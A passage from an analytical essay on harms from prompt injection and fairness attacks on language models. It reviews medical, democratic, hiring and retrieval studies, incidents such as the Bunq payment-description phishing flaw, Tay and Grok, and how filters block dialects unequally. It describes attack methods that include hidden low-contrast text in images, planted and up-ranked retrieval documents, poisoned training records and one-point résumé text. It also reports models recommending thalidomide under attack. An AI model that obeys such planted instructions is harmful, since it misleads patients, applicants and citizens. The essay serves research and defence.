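2. *Controllability.* The attacker now determines what the site publishes, and its editors do not.
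3. *Disinformation.* The attacker has the model write that the tap water in one district is unsafe, and readers pass the story on.
4. *Distorted decisions.* Residents who receive the story from a neighbour stop drinking the water. Kato and colleagues classify this as a breach of the "human-centric principle", that AI should benefit people.

The first two steps are nearly the same event, since an attacker who can dictate the summary has taken control of it from the editors. The third depends on what the attacker wants and how many people the site reaches. The fourth depends on whether residents believe the story and what they lose by acting on it. Assessing the later steps therefore requires evidence about people, which no test of the model can provide.

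The same harm may also be possible without the injection. Anyone can write a false story about tap water, with or without an AI system, and Kato and colleagues stress that people can misuse a system that works perfectly. The injection adds the news site's audience and reputation. To work out how much harm the flaw caused, an investigator would have to compare the effects of the hijacked summary with those of the same story posted by a stranger.

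### The route to a lost job

The map lists "Loss of job or life opportunities due to biased AI output" under fairness to users. Kato and colleagues attribute this harm to a loss of integrity, controllability or output fairness. Prompt injection can therefore lead to it either by producing harmful responses or by taking control away from the administrators.

The middle of this route is thin. The entry for biased output names one specific cause, bias in the training data, and does not mention injection. The map thus connects a hidden instruction to a lost job without explaining how the instruction would make the output biased. An applicant who hides a command in a résumé and gains a higher score may displace a better candidate. That candidate has lost an opportunity, but the system need not have treated any group worse than another. (An attacker can aim at a group deliberately, in what researchers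 call a fairness attack, but that takes more than a bare loss of control.)

The map also places its fairness entry oddly, under consumers. Kato and colleagues define a consumer as someone who "utilizes AI or AI systems", which in recruitment means the employer. The system judges the applicant, who may not know it exists. Uploading a résumé arguably does not make an applicant a user, any more than being fingerprinted makes a suspect a user of the fingerprint database. If applicants are non-users, the map has no fairness entry for them, and a company using it to check for harm to outsiders would overlook them. Kato and colleagues accept that their categories are too broad and recommend finer ones.

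The map also covers loss of trust only briefly. Trustworthiness means that "output from AI is reliable", which describes the system rather than people's attitudes to it. Those attitudes appear mainly as the provider's reputation, which a breach of any of the nine properties can damage. The map therefore records lost trust as harm to the company. It has no entry for patients who stop believing sound advice or keep believing bad advice.

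Press coverage has made the connection sound firmer than the research does. Help Net Security's *AI Security Map*, an article about the research, begins with the claim that one injection in a customer chatbot can leak data, damage trust and attract regulators "in hours". Kato and colleagues give no time scale and did not measure trust.

### What would make a link causal

Kato and colleagues made the connections in the map by hand, based on the literature. They acknowledge this and say that the degree of each impact is unclear and that they have not tried to quantify risk. An arrow from controllability to medical care means that somebody considers the connection plausible. It does not show how often attacks lead to that harm, or whether any ever has.

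Kato and colleagues tried out the map by giving the language model GPT-4.1 a list of the impacts and a news article about criminals misusing AI, and asking which impacts the article described. The model returned four system properties and two effects on people. One of those effects was the human-centric principle, which they considered a valuable result because it was not obvious from the news. This suggests that the map can prompt people to think of more effects, but the trial did not test whether any of the links is real, because GPT-4.1 could only choose from the list.

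A little arithmetic shows what a test would need. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability $f_1$ under attack and $f_0$ without an attack. Somebody acts on a wrong answer with probability $a$, and acting on it causes harm with probability $h$. If people treat wrong answers alike whatever caused them, the attack raises the risk of harm by

$$(f_1 - f_0)\times a\times h.$$

In an invented example, an attack raises the share of wrong answers from 20% to 90%, 30% of people who get a wrong answer act on it, and 20% of those who act are harmed. The attack then adds 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.042, or about four harmed people for every hundred attacks. A reader who saw only the 90% figure would expect far more harm.

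A causal claim needs evidence for each part of this product. A comparison without the attack is needed to estimate $f_0$, because models also make mistakes when nobody attacks them. Measuring the middle step shows whether the attack worked by the supposed route, for instance whether a doctor read the false report and changed the treatment because of it. Observing the outcome shows whether anybody was worse off, such as a patient whose tumour grew untreated.

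The last of these is hard to obtain ethically. No ethics committee would let researchers plant false reports in the care of real patients. Researchers can measure $a$ by asking doctors to make mock decisions, but evidence about $h$ has to come mostly from real incidents or from existing medical knowledge, such as the effects of late treatment. An experiment that tests only the early links can still be good, as long as nobody reads it as evidence for the whole chain.

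### Experiments in medicine

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested models that interpret images as well as text. They took images from 18 cancer patients, three for each of six kinds of imaging, including CT scans, skin photographs and tissue slides. Every image contained a malignant lesion that doctors had confirmed under the microscope. The researchers asked each model to describe the image, with and without an added instruction to report a healthy organ. They put this instruction in the written prompt, the image itself or an earlier image, and made 594 attacks in total.

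| Model | Lesions missed without attack | Lesions missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Reka Core missed the most lesions under attack, but the first column shows that it also missed the most without one. The attack raised the share of missed lesions more for GPT-4o (by 67 percentage points) than for Reka Core (by 51). On both models, text that was tiny or nearly the colour of its background worked about as well as easily readable text. Low-contrast text worked less well on Claude 3 Opus, presumably because the model often failed to read it. Clusmann and colleagues also tested two defences, a reminder about ethical standards and a second copy of the model that checked the first. Only the reminder helped, and only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the attack success rate fell from 64.8%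 to 27.8%.

The experiment has a proper comparison, but the sample is small and the physician who scored the answers knew which ones came from attacks. It followed the chain only as far as the model's description of the image, and no doctor read these descriptions or made a decision based on them. The lesions also looked highly suspicious, so a doctor who saw both the image and the report would probably notice the contradiction. The danger is greater where the model's report determines whether a doctor looks at the image at all, as it would if a hospital used the model to sort a queue of scans.

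These models date from 2024. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, tested four somewhat newer models on video instead of still images. The test used 100 clips of operations and endoscopies and eight kinds of task, such as spotting a polyp or a surgical needle. Adding misleading text to the prompt lowered accuracy from 80% to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best performer, and from 65–74% to 21–26% for the other three.

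Zhang and colleagues also varied how long misleading text stayed on the screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell to 71% when the text appeared only briefly at the start of a clip, and to 50% when it stayed throughout. This is better evidence of causation than a single comparison, because the effect grew with the length of exposure. On clips without any bleeding, text falsely indicating bleeding reduced the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-VL from 70% to 3%. An attacker could therefore cause a surgeon either to overlook real bleeding or to search for bleeding that does not exist.

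In one part of the study, the models had to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before giving a verdict. Under attack, these intermediate assessments also became less accurate. Zhang and colleagues infer that the planted text disrupts the models' perception rather than only replacing the final answer. They may be right, but a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. The effect on a patient would also depend on what the surgeon did next, which the study did not test because no surgeon took part.

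Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, studied a case in which a model advises patients directly, with no doctor involved. They wrote scripted conversations for 12 medical situations and ran each one three times on three small commercial models, with and without injection. For the injection, they added hidden instructions to the patient's third message, sometimes supported by invented research. The models gave unsafe or inappropriate advice in 102 of 108 conversations with injection (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without it (3.7%). Two exchanges later, the bad advice persisted in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations.

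In 45 of the attacked conversations, the attacker tried to make the model recommend red ginseng, which might delay proper treatment for a patient with diabetes or high blood pressure. A far more dangerous attack tried to make the model recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. Claude 3 Haiku refused in all three attempts, while the other two models recommended the drug every time. In a further test on larger models, the thalidomide attack succeeded in five out of five attempts against both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four out of five against Claude 4.5 Sonnet. None of these larger models recommended thalidomide without the attack.

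For opioids, half of the attacked dialogues still contained an inappropriate recommendation by the end of the conversation, but so did 28% of the unattacked ones. More than half of the apparent effect would therefore have occurred without an attacker.

Lee and colleagues imagined malicious code in the patient's browser, for example in an extension, that adds text to a message before it reaches the model. This can happen, but such code could probably rewrite the model's answer too, in which case the model's resistance to injection would make no difference. The results apply more naturally to text that a medical assistant collects from web pages or patient documents, though Lee and colleagues did not test that route. Like the other two studies, theirs followed the chain only as far as the model's output. Five clinicians graded how dangerous each piece of advice could be, but no patient received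 it. Some patients would have ignored it, and a pregnant woman would normally need a prescriber to obtain thalidomide. Red ginseng is sold without a prescription, so the milder advice to take it may lead to harm in fewer steps.

### An experiment in digital democracy

Injection could also distort a collective decision. Researchers in digital democracy use language models to draft consensus statements, short texts meant to express what a group of citizens can agree on. Each participant writes an opinion, and the model reads them all. Any participant can therefore attempt an injection, and the organisers cannot remove that opportunity without excluding the citizens whose views they want.

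In *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) tested prompt injection using opinions from a 2023 British experiment in which groups of about five people discussed public policy. For 62 policy questions, they replaced one participant's opinion with planted text and checked whether the consensus draft kept its original position (for, against or undecided). Drafts on education and environmental policy were easier to shift than those on public spending. In the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) extended the work to seven models and 35,521 pairs of drafts, each pair containing one draft produced with an attack and one without.

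Groups without a clear majority were the most vulnerable. Planted text in favour of the policy turned undecided drafts into agreement in 79.2% of cases, and drafts that had opposed the policy in 58%. Plain commands and claims that no agreement was possible worked better than emotional appeals or invented statistics. Attacks also had more effect when they favoured positions in the manifestos of right-wing unionist parties than those of left-wing parties that support independence. No party took part in the discussions, and Gudiño-Rosero matched the questions to manifestos afterwards, so the result suggests who might gain from such attacks but is not evidence that anyone has tried them.

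The comparison without an attack has two weaknesses. Gudiño-Rosero kept only the pairs in which the unattacked draft had matched the majority view, which sets the error rate without an attack at zero. A language model's output varies from one run to the next, so a second unattacked draft would sometimes have missed the majority view too. Planting the text also removed a real opinion from a group of three to six people, which could change the balance of opinion even if the planted text did not manipulate the model.

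In the thesis's tests on one model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, the attacks changed the stance of 57.9% of drafts. The thesis's defence used a detector that found and deleted 99.3% of the planted texts, yet the rate fell only to 47.7%. In nearly all of those cases the planted text never reached the model, so something else caused most of the remaining changes. Gudiño-Rosero had already recalculated the majority to allow for the deleted participant, so the most likely explanation is that the model counts opinions poorly. The rate fell to 20.2% after further steps, mainly training the model to tally the opinions before writing.

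The planted text still had an effect. Attacks for and against a policy both removed one opinion, so comparing them avoids the problem. Text against the policy turned 49.2% of undecided drafts into disagreement, so it can have turned at most 50.8% into agreement. Text in favour turned 79.2% into agreement. The content of the planted text therefore accounts for a difference of at least 28 percentage points.

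The two studies measured the chain only as far as the stance of the drafts, and neither showed the altered drafts to people. In the original British experiment, participants criticised the drafts and chose a final statement, so a group that had mostly opposed a policy might well reject a draft in its favour. An undecided group might be less likely to notice the change, and undecided groups' drafts were also the easiest to shift. Gudiño and colleagues cite an experiment in which chatbots taught young voters much about the parties' positions but had only modest effects on how they intended to vote. Manipulated chatbots might have larger or smaller effects than these honest ones, but the finding is a reason not to assume that changing a text changes a decision.

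### Harm to real people

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory about real victims. Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026), a warning to US state and local governments, reported in March that hostile groups were already testing prompt injection to steal information and gain access to systems. In August, Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to use it against AI agents. Both reports describe what attackers are preparing or trying, and several more steps would have to follow before a person was harmed.

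People and companies have also used injection for their own ends. Gudiño and colleagues mention academics who hid instructions in their papers to obtain favourable reviews from AI. Antipov (2026) reports in a Russian-language news article, *Первый прецедент промпт-инъекции в иске*, that a court barred a plaintiff from filing documents electronically because of a hidden prompt for AI. The known consequence fell on the person who planted the prompt, but if it had worked, it would have harmed the opposing party, who might not have learned why.

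The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported in December that Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending prompts that asked visiting AI agents for local data and their operating instructions. The company had treated the prompts as a measure against abuse of its services. The case shows that the attacker can be the provider of a service, not only a criminal. But a request for data is only the first step in a chain that can lead to harm, and the report does not identify anyone harmed by the practice.

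Other cases are near misses. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a flaw at a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Anyone could send a customer two cents and put an instruction in the payment description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, it would read the description and could then present a personalised phishing message inside the bank's own app. The account comes from Blue41, a security company describing its own success. Its testers found the flaw, which was then fixed, and demonstrated the chain as far as the phishing message. They did not show a customer believing the message and losing money. Many reports of broken AI agents likewise show an attack but no resulting harm. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four attacks in ten days in July, all by research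 teams.

The public record consists mostly of attempts, demonstrations and repaired flaws. It contains hardly any cases in which investigators traced a lost job, an injury or a wrong medical decision back to a prompt injection.

This could mean that such harm is rare, or that it is hard to see. The explanation may differ between direct and indirect harms. Direct harms tend to leave traces, such as an emptied account or stolen records offered for sale, and banks and regulators look for them. If injection often caused large direct losses, more cases would probably have surfaced by now. The lack of reported indirect harms is much weaker evidence that they are rare, because victims may have no way to detect them. An applicant who lost to a manipulated résumé gets the same rejection email as everyone else who was turned down.

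### People who never used the system

Indirect harm is hardest to see when it falls on non-users. A user can read the output, compare it with another source and complain to the provider. In the case imagined by Lee and colleagues, the patient is the user and could ask a pharmacist whether the advice makes sense. In Clusmann and colleagues' scenario, the doctor or hospital operates the model, so patients might never see its description of their scan, or know that a model had described it. Participants in a digital-democracy exercise can object to a draft, but the citizens who must live with the resulting policy usually cannot.

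Common safeguards are designed for users too. Only the user sees a notice that AI makes mistakes. The user is also the one asked to confirm an action, and may have no reason to protect a stranger. Even advice on the wider effects of AI can leave out non-users. In Help Net Security, Melissa Ruzzi, a director at the security firm AppOmni, sensibly recommends that companies begin by mapping who uses a system and what its answers are about. Her examples are employees, business customers and members of the public who use the system. A company that followed these examples literally would list the recruiter who reads a model's ranking of job applicants, but not the applicants.

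Harm to non-users is also harder to measure. Researchers can recruit users through the product and ask them what happened, but to find harmed non-users they need the organisation's records of whom the system judged, what it read about them and what the staff then decided. Without those records, even a person who suspects an attack cannot compare the decision with the one the system would have produced from clean input.

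## How attacks and defences can discriminate

A rejected applicant can rarely tell whether an attack changed the decision, but an organisation that compares thousands of decisions by sex, race or language can at least see whether one group fares worse than another. American law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because they belong to a group, as when a bank refuses loans to women. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral practice burdens one group more than another, as when a minimum height for a job excludes more women than men. An employer may be able to justify such a practice if the job requires it.

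A common measure of disparate impact is the selection-rate ratio:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{share of the group that is selected}}{\text{share of the most-selected group that is selected}}.$$

In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a "four-fifths" guideline for employment. They would generally regard a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates as evidence of disparate impact. If a company hires 30 of 100 male applicants and 21 of 100 female applicants, the ratio is 0.7. This is only a rule of thumb, since a small company can fall below 0.8 by chance. It also works badly for rare errors. Suppose a security filter wrongly blocks 2% of one group's messages and 10% of another's. The shares that get through are 98% and 90%, so the ratio is 0.92, well above the threshold, even though the filter wrongly blocks one group five times as often.

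Discrimination is narrower than unfairness. An applicant who cheats with a hidden instruction does not necessarily disadvantage any particular group. The trick would have a disparate impact if, for example, most of the people who knew about it came from one group.

Bias that an attack causes is different from bias the system already had. If a system approves 60% of men and 50% of women in normal use, and 60% of men and 35% of women under attack, the attack accounts for 15 points of the 25-point gap in approval rates.

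### Attacks aimed at a group

In a fairness attack, the attacker tries to make a system treat a chosen group worse. The best-developed examples use data poisoning, in which an attacker adds false records to a model's training data. Like prompt injection, data poisoning corrupts what the system takes in, but it changes the model itself rather than the text that a trained model receives.

Chan and Tong (2025) tested such an attack in *Adversarial Bias*, using three standard datasets that cover credit in Germany, drug use, and reoffending by American defendants (the COMPAS data). The attacker, who wants to favour one gender, trains a stand-in model and looks for people whose predicted outcome conflicts with that aim, such as members of the other gender with a good predicted outcome. The attacker then adds copies of their records with the outcome reversed, retrains the model and repeats the process.

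Chan and Tong proved that a version of this attack must eventually succeed against naive Bayes, a simple type of classifier. For each possible outcome *y*, naive Bayes calculates a score from the person's group *s* and other facts *x*, and predicts the outcome with the higher score:

$$P(y)\,P(s\mid y)\prod_i P(x_i\mid y).$$

The attacker adds false records in which the favoured gender always has the good outcome and the other gender always has the bad one. These records also make the two outcomes equally common and the other facts uninformative, so only *P(s|y)*, the link between outcome and gender, still favours one outcome over the other. Each false record strengthens that link, and with enough of them the model predicts from gender alone.

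Chan and Tong measured unfairness in two ways. The parity gap is the difference between the genders in how often the model predicts a good outcome. The odds gap is the same difference calculated separately for people whose true outcome was good and people whose true outcome was bad, taking the larger of the two. The table gives results for a logistic regression model on the COMPAS data, when the attacker could add as many false records as there were real ones. It compares their attack with two versions of an older attack called random anchoring. All figures are changes in percentage points from the clean model.

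| Attack | Accuracy | Parity gap | Odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and Tong's attack | −28.1 | +76.8 | +77.0 |
| Random anchoring, tuned for unfairness | −13.4 | +60.8 | +66.5 |
| Random anchoring, tuned for accuracy | −0.3 | +15.5 | +33.6 |

At this budget, Chan and Tong's attack reduced overall accuracy by 4 to 42 points across twelve combinations of dataset and model, and by at least 18 points in eleven of them. These results contradict their claim that the attack is stealthy because it preserves overall accuracy. Most teams would notice the drop, even if they never compared the groups.

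An attack this strong inevitably reduces accuracy somewhat. In the COMPAS training data, 19% of people belong to the favoured gender, and 65.5% of them had the good outcome. Of the other 81%, 47.4% had the bad outcome. A model that predicted from gender alone would therefore be right about 51% of the time (0.19 × 0.655 + 0.81 × 0.474), while one that predicted a good outcome for everyone would be right 55% of the time.

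Moderate attacks are more dangerous. The accuracy-tuned version of random anchoring widened the odds gap by a third of its possible range but barely reduced accuracy, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed it. However, the attack was unreliable and made some of the other models fairer. It also requires the attacker to add thousands of records to someone else's training data.

In *Bias Amplification in RAG*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied an attack closer to prompt injection. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and puts the most relevant ones in the model's input alongside the user's question. The researchers planted documents that looked scholarly but supported stereotypes, then asked four models questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. When asked who performs well in maths, for example, the models could choose a woman,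 a man or "can't be determined".

Wang and colleagues combined two measures of group fairness into a score from 0 (extremely unfair) to 1 (completely fair). On positive questions about gender, ChatGPT-4o-mini's score fell from 1.0 to 0.294, and the share of stereotyped answers rose from 33% to 80%. The model now chose one gender twelve times as often as the other. These rates are consistent with a test of only 15 questions, in which it chose men twelve times and women once. Its initial score of 1.0 meant only that it had chosen both genders equally often, and it had given the unbiased answer to just a third of the questions.

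This was one of the worst results. On questions about race from another test, StereoSet, the same model's score fell only from 0.482 to 0.449 after the attack, so nearly all of that unfairness was already there. The measures could also disagree. Llama-3-8B's share of stereotyped answers about age rose from 20% to 90%, yet its fairness score improved slightly, from 0.842 to 0.855, so a buyer who saw only the score would miss the attack's effect.

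Wang and colleagues also tried ordinary prompt injection, with instructions hidden in otherwise harmless documents. On the positive gender questions, it lowered ChatGPT-4o-mini's score to 0.565 and raised the share of stereotyped answers to 75%. This links hidden instructions to biased output, a connection the AI Security Map left out, though only for one model on a small test. In the stronger attack, besides planting documents, the attacker altered the numbers that the search software uses to compare documents with questions, and moved the planted documents to the front of the index. Someone who can only upload a file could not normally do either.

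*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, found that existing fairness attacks mainly use poisoned documents or backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. The survey lists prompt injection among attacks on accuracy. An attacker could write an injection that targets a group, but researchers have hardly studied how well that works.

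### Protection that varies by language

An attacker who does not target any group can still harm one group more than others if safeguards work less well in that group's language. This would be disparate impact, since the unequal harm does not require intent.

Government AI safety institutes and partner offices tested the safety of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models were usually slightly less safe in other languages than in English, though results in every language stayed within about 10–15% of the English ones. Protection was weakest in the combined category of jailbreaking and prompt injection, tested with 251 prompts. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then some of the harmful instructions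 anyway.

The institutes ran the tests only once in most languages, and they merged the developer's instructions with the attacker's text into a single message, which makes an attack harder to recognise. Both models are now old. Still, native speakers checked the translations and people graded the answers, so the quality control was better than in most multilingual tests.

The gap between languages depends heavily on the model. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports how often models complied with harmful requests in various languages. In ten of these languages, from Albanian to Dutch, Qwen-27B and gpt-oss complied less than 1% of the time. Apertus-70B complied with 7.9% of the requests in Arabic and 20.6% in Bulgarian, and Llama-70B with 1.2% in Dutch and 12.2% in Chinese. Languages with little training data were not always the least protected. Olmo-32B complied least often in Amharic,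 at 3.9%. Such figures can mislead, however, because an incoherent answer is useless to attackers and honest users alike, and Apertus-70B got stuck repeating itself on most Amharic prompts.

These tests use requests that a user types, so they measure resistance to jailbreaking more than resistance to indirect injection. In an indirect attack, the attacker chooses the language, so if a model is easiest to manipulate in Bulgarian, the attacker can use Bulgarian against an English-speaking user. A weakness in one language could therefore harm speakers of every language about equally.

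Real attacks suggest that English is the more common choice. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of injection detectors built from 38,675 web pages, most of them containing injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered. In 24.4% of cases the injection and the page had no language in common, usually because the injection was in English and the page was not. The collection includes 3,210 pages in Russian but 708 injections in Russian. To protect Russian readers, developers therefore need to measure how often a model follows an English command inside a Russian page, which they cannot do with a test that translates both the page and the attack into Russian.

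### Defences that block some groups more

Filters can miss attacks, and they can also raise false alarms by blocking harmless text. A false alarm can harm someone even when there is no attacker. If a filter raises more false alarms for one group than for others, the security measure itself has a disparate impact.

The clearest measurements come from filters for harmful content, which, like injection detectors, judge text before a model acts on it. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) took 2,400 harmless requests for images, such as an unmade bed with a laptop on it, and had a language model rewrite them in five English dialects. They ran all the versions through NSFW-T, an open-source filter. The last column of the table applies the selection-rate ratio to the share of harmless requests that got through.

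| Variety of English | Harmless requests blocked | Ratio to the best-treated group |
|---|---|---|
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 1.00 |
| Standard American | 15.6% | 0.92 |
| Indian | 15.7% | 0.92 |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 0.86 |
| African American Vernacular | 32.4% | 0.74 |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 0.61 |

The four-fifths guideline applies to employment, but using it here shows how much the choice of comparison matters. African American Vernacular English falls below 0.8 in the table, where it is compared with Jamaican English, but it would just pass, at 0.80, if compared with Standard American English.

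Kim and colleagues tested whether the filter was simply reacting to unusual spelling. They added random typing errors to the standard requests until the text differed from the original as much as the dialect versions did, by a numerical measure of similarity. The rate of false alarms changed by less than half a percentage point, so the filter was reacting to something about the dialects themselves.

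The main cause seems to be a lack of dialect examples in the training data. When Kim and colleagues trained filters of the same kind on Standard American English alone, the false-alarm rates for dialects differed from the rate for Standard American English by an average of 11.5 points. The difference fell to 5.2 points when dialects made up 0.5% of the training data, and to about 0.1 at 1%. Results varied widely between runs when dialect examples were this scarce, but a small amount of extra dialect data evidently reduces the difference substantially. Actual datasets may contain even less dialect text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American language makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets used to train language models.

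OpenAI's moderation tool made the opposite error. It hardly ever blocked harmless requests in any dialect, but it caught only 30.0% of harmful requests in Standard American English, 26.9% in African American Vernacular and 25.4% in Jamaican English. Speakers of a dialect may therefore get too much filtering from one product and too little from another. No native speakers wrote or checked the dialect versions, so the exact rates may not hold for real users. The direction for African American English agrees with earlier research summarised in *Dialect vs Demographics*, where detectors flagged it disproportionately even when the text did not mention race.

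There is weaker evidence of similar patterns in other filters. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that the verdicts of three AI safety filters partly matched those of a simple list of banned sexual words. Earlier research had shown that such lists remove harmless writing by queer people and sex educators. The partial match is a reason to test the filters on such writing, but it does not show that they wrongly block it. *IndicJR* (2026) found that refusals of harmless requests in South Asian languages were concentrated in certain combinations of model and language. Some of these refusals were in English, so users may not have been able to read the explanation.

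Far less is known about injection detectors. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra, when asked to find injections, wrongly flagged 14–15% of clean web pages, compared with 4–5% for Claude Opus 5.5. They break these rates down by the format in which the model received each page, but not by the page's language, although the collection records it. Anyone with the data could calculate the rates for common languages. At a false-alarm rate of 14%, the 748 clean Russian pages in the test set would give a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The test set has only 82 clean Hindi pages, which would give a margin of about 7.5 points, too wide to detect anything but a large difference.

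False alarms on web pages also affect people who never use the detector. When Chen and colleagues placed their detector in front of a browser agent, the detector blocked 6.9% of clean pages, and the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 97.9% to 91.2%. If the detector blocks a shop's page, the shop may lose a customer without finding out.

Injection detectors may wrongly flag bilingual sites, because many real injections also look like an English passage on a Hindi page. A detector of AI-written text does a different job, but its errors give some idea of the risk. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that one such detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages, although its developers had set it to a false-positive rate of 1% on benchmark texts. These figures are somewhat too high, because the researchers counted any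 AI-written page in their comparison sample as a false alarm, but that alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

*Sentra-Guard* (2025) tests a detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections in English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi, and reports a false alarm rate below 2.1% in each language. The detector translates text before checking it, which may even out differences between languages. However, the developers were testing their own product, and rates below 2.1% could still differ greatly in relative terms, for example 0.2% in one language and 2% in another.

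Nobody appears to have measured how often injection detectors raise false alarms on different English dialects, or on pages with a lot of accessibility text, which describes images and buttons to blind people who use screen readers. Most sighted visitors never see this text, so attackers hide injections in it. Chen and colleagues found such injections on 136 of the pages they examined. A detector that learns to associate invisible text with attacks might therefore block the sites that have done most to serve blind visitors. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

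### Tay and Grok

Two well-known chatbots publicly abused groups of people, and it is unclear which of these incidents count as security failures. The harm was degrading speech rather than a lower selection rate, because neither bot made decisions about jobs or loans.

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it had posted racist and antisemitic messages. Peter Lee, a Microsoft executive, wrote on the company's blog that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. He took responsibility for Microsoft's failure to foresee this kind of attack but did not explain what the vulnerability was. By this account, outsiders deliberately steered the bot by talking to it, as in later direct prompt injection attacks. One could also argue that Tay was working as designed, because it was built to learn conversation from strangers.

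Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, had two incidents in 2025. In May, it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's standing instructions, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person. Outsiders could not normally edit those instructions, so this looks like the work of an insider. It is also a clear example of a loss of integrity in the traditional security sense.

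In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. This time xAI blamed its own update, which had been active for 16 hours. The update had added old instructions telling Grok not to worry about offending the politically correct and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so Grok gave extremist replies to extremist posts. Nobody had broken in, and xAI had written the instructions itself, even if it had not intended the effect. The mechanism still resembles indirect injection, because text by strangers determined how the bot behaved.

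All three explanations come from the company responsible, and it is more comfortable for a company to blame an attack than to admit a mistake. The cause made little difference to the people the bots abused, but if the explanations are accurate, the remedies differ. Tay needed better handling of hostile users, Grok in May needed tighter control over who could edit its instructions, and Grok in July needed someone to test the instructions on hateful posts before release.

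### Discrimination without an attacker

*Decoding the Black Box* (Tallam, 2025) discusses Tay alongside the algorithm that the UK used to award A-level grades in 2020, after the pandemic cancelled exams. Nobody attacked that algorithm, but it could mark down strong pupils at schools that had done badly before, because it took schools' past results into account. Much of the bias in this section likewise needs no attacker. NSFW-T blocks harmless requests in Chicano English every day, and ChatGPT-4o-mini scored badly on race before anyone planted a document. A critic can reasonably conclude that security is the wrong way to frame the problem, and that money for work on fairness attacks would do more good if spent on ordinary audits.

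The main reply is that an audit of the clean system cannot reveal bias that appears only under attack. Let *p* be the share of cases that contain an attacker's text, and let the gap between two groups be $g_0$ in clean cases and $g_1$ in attacked ones. If both groups meet the attack equally often, the overall gap is

$$(1-p)\,g_0 + p\,g_1.$$

An audit that uses only clean test cases has *p* = 0, so it measures only $g_0$. Even records from actual use may show only a small gap. If 2% of cases contain the attack, and it creates a 40-point gap among those cases in an otherwise fair system, the overall gap is 0.8 points. An auditor would probably attribute that to chance, although the people in the attacked cases suffered severe discrimination.

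This reply holds best for attacks that stay dormant most of the time. Tran and colleagues describe backdoors in which poisoned documents surface only when a question contains the trigger, and the system otherwise behaves normally. The reply is much weaker for poisoned training data, because that bias is permanently in the model and an ordinary audit done after the poisoning will find it. Chan and Tong themselves recommend monitoring fairness, which is what the critic wants to fund.

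Security teams also have to deal with discrimination because they choose the filters and decide how strict to make them. On one page format, Chen and colleagues could cut their detector's false alarm rate from 7.4% to 0.9% by changing its threshold, but it would then miss more attacks. An auditor who tests only the main model will miss the people whose input the filter blocked before it reached the model.

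An audit covering all of this would run the same cases with and without an attack, each with the defence on and off, and compare the results by group. The runs with neither measure existing bias, and turning on the defence without an attack shows whether false alarms add to it. The runs with an attack show whether it harms one group more than others and whether the defence protects all groups equally.

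## Hidden instructions in job applications

Such an audit, comparing results with and without an attack for each group, would be especially useful in hiring. Researchers have so far measured its parts separately, but they have studied résumé screening more closely than most other uses of AI to evaluate people. Résumés are unusually well suited to indirect prompt injection because applicants write the document that the model evaluates. Applicants' main difficulty is that a recruiter may open the same file, so they have to hide any added text from human readers, for instance by setting it in one-point type.

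### How many résumés contain hidden text

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. One collection held 83,277 résumés from July 2024 to November 2025, and the other held 113,405 from employers' applicant-tracking systems, going back to July 2019. The team's main detector first applies simple rules to find text that a reader could hardly see, such as type smaller than four points or letters almost the colour of the page. A language model then judges whether somebody hid each suspicious passage on purpose.

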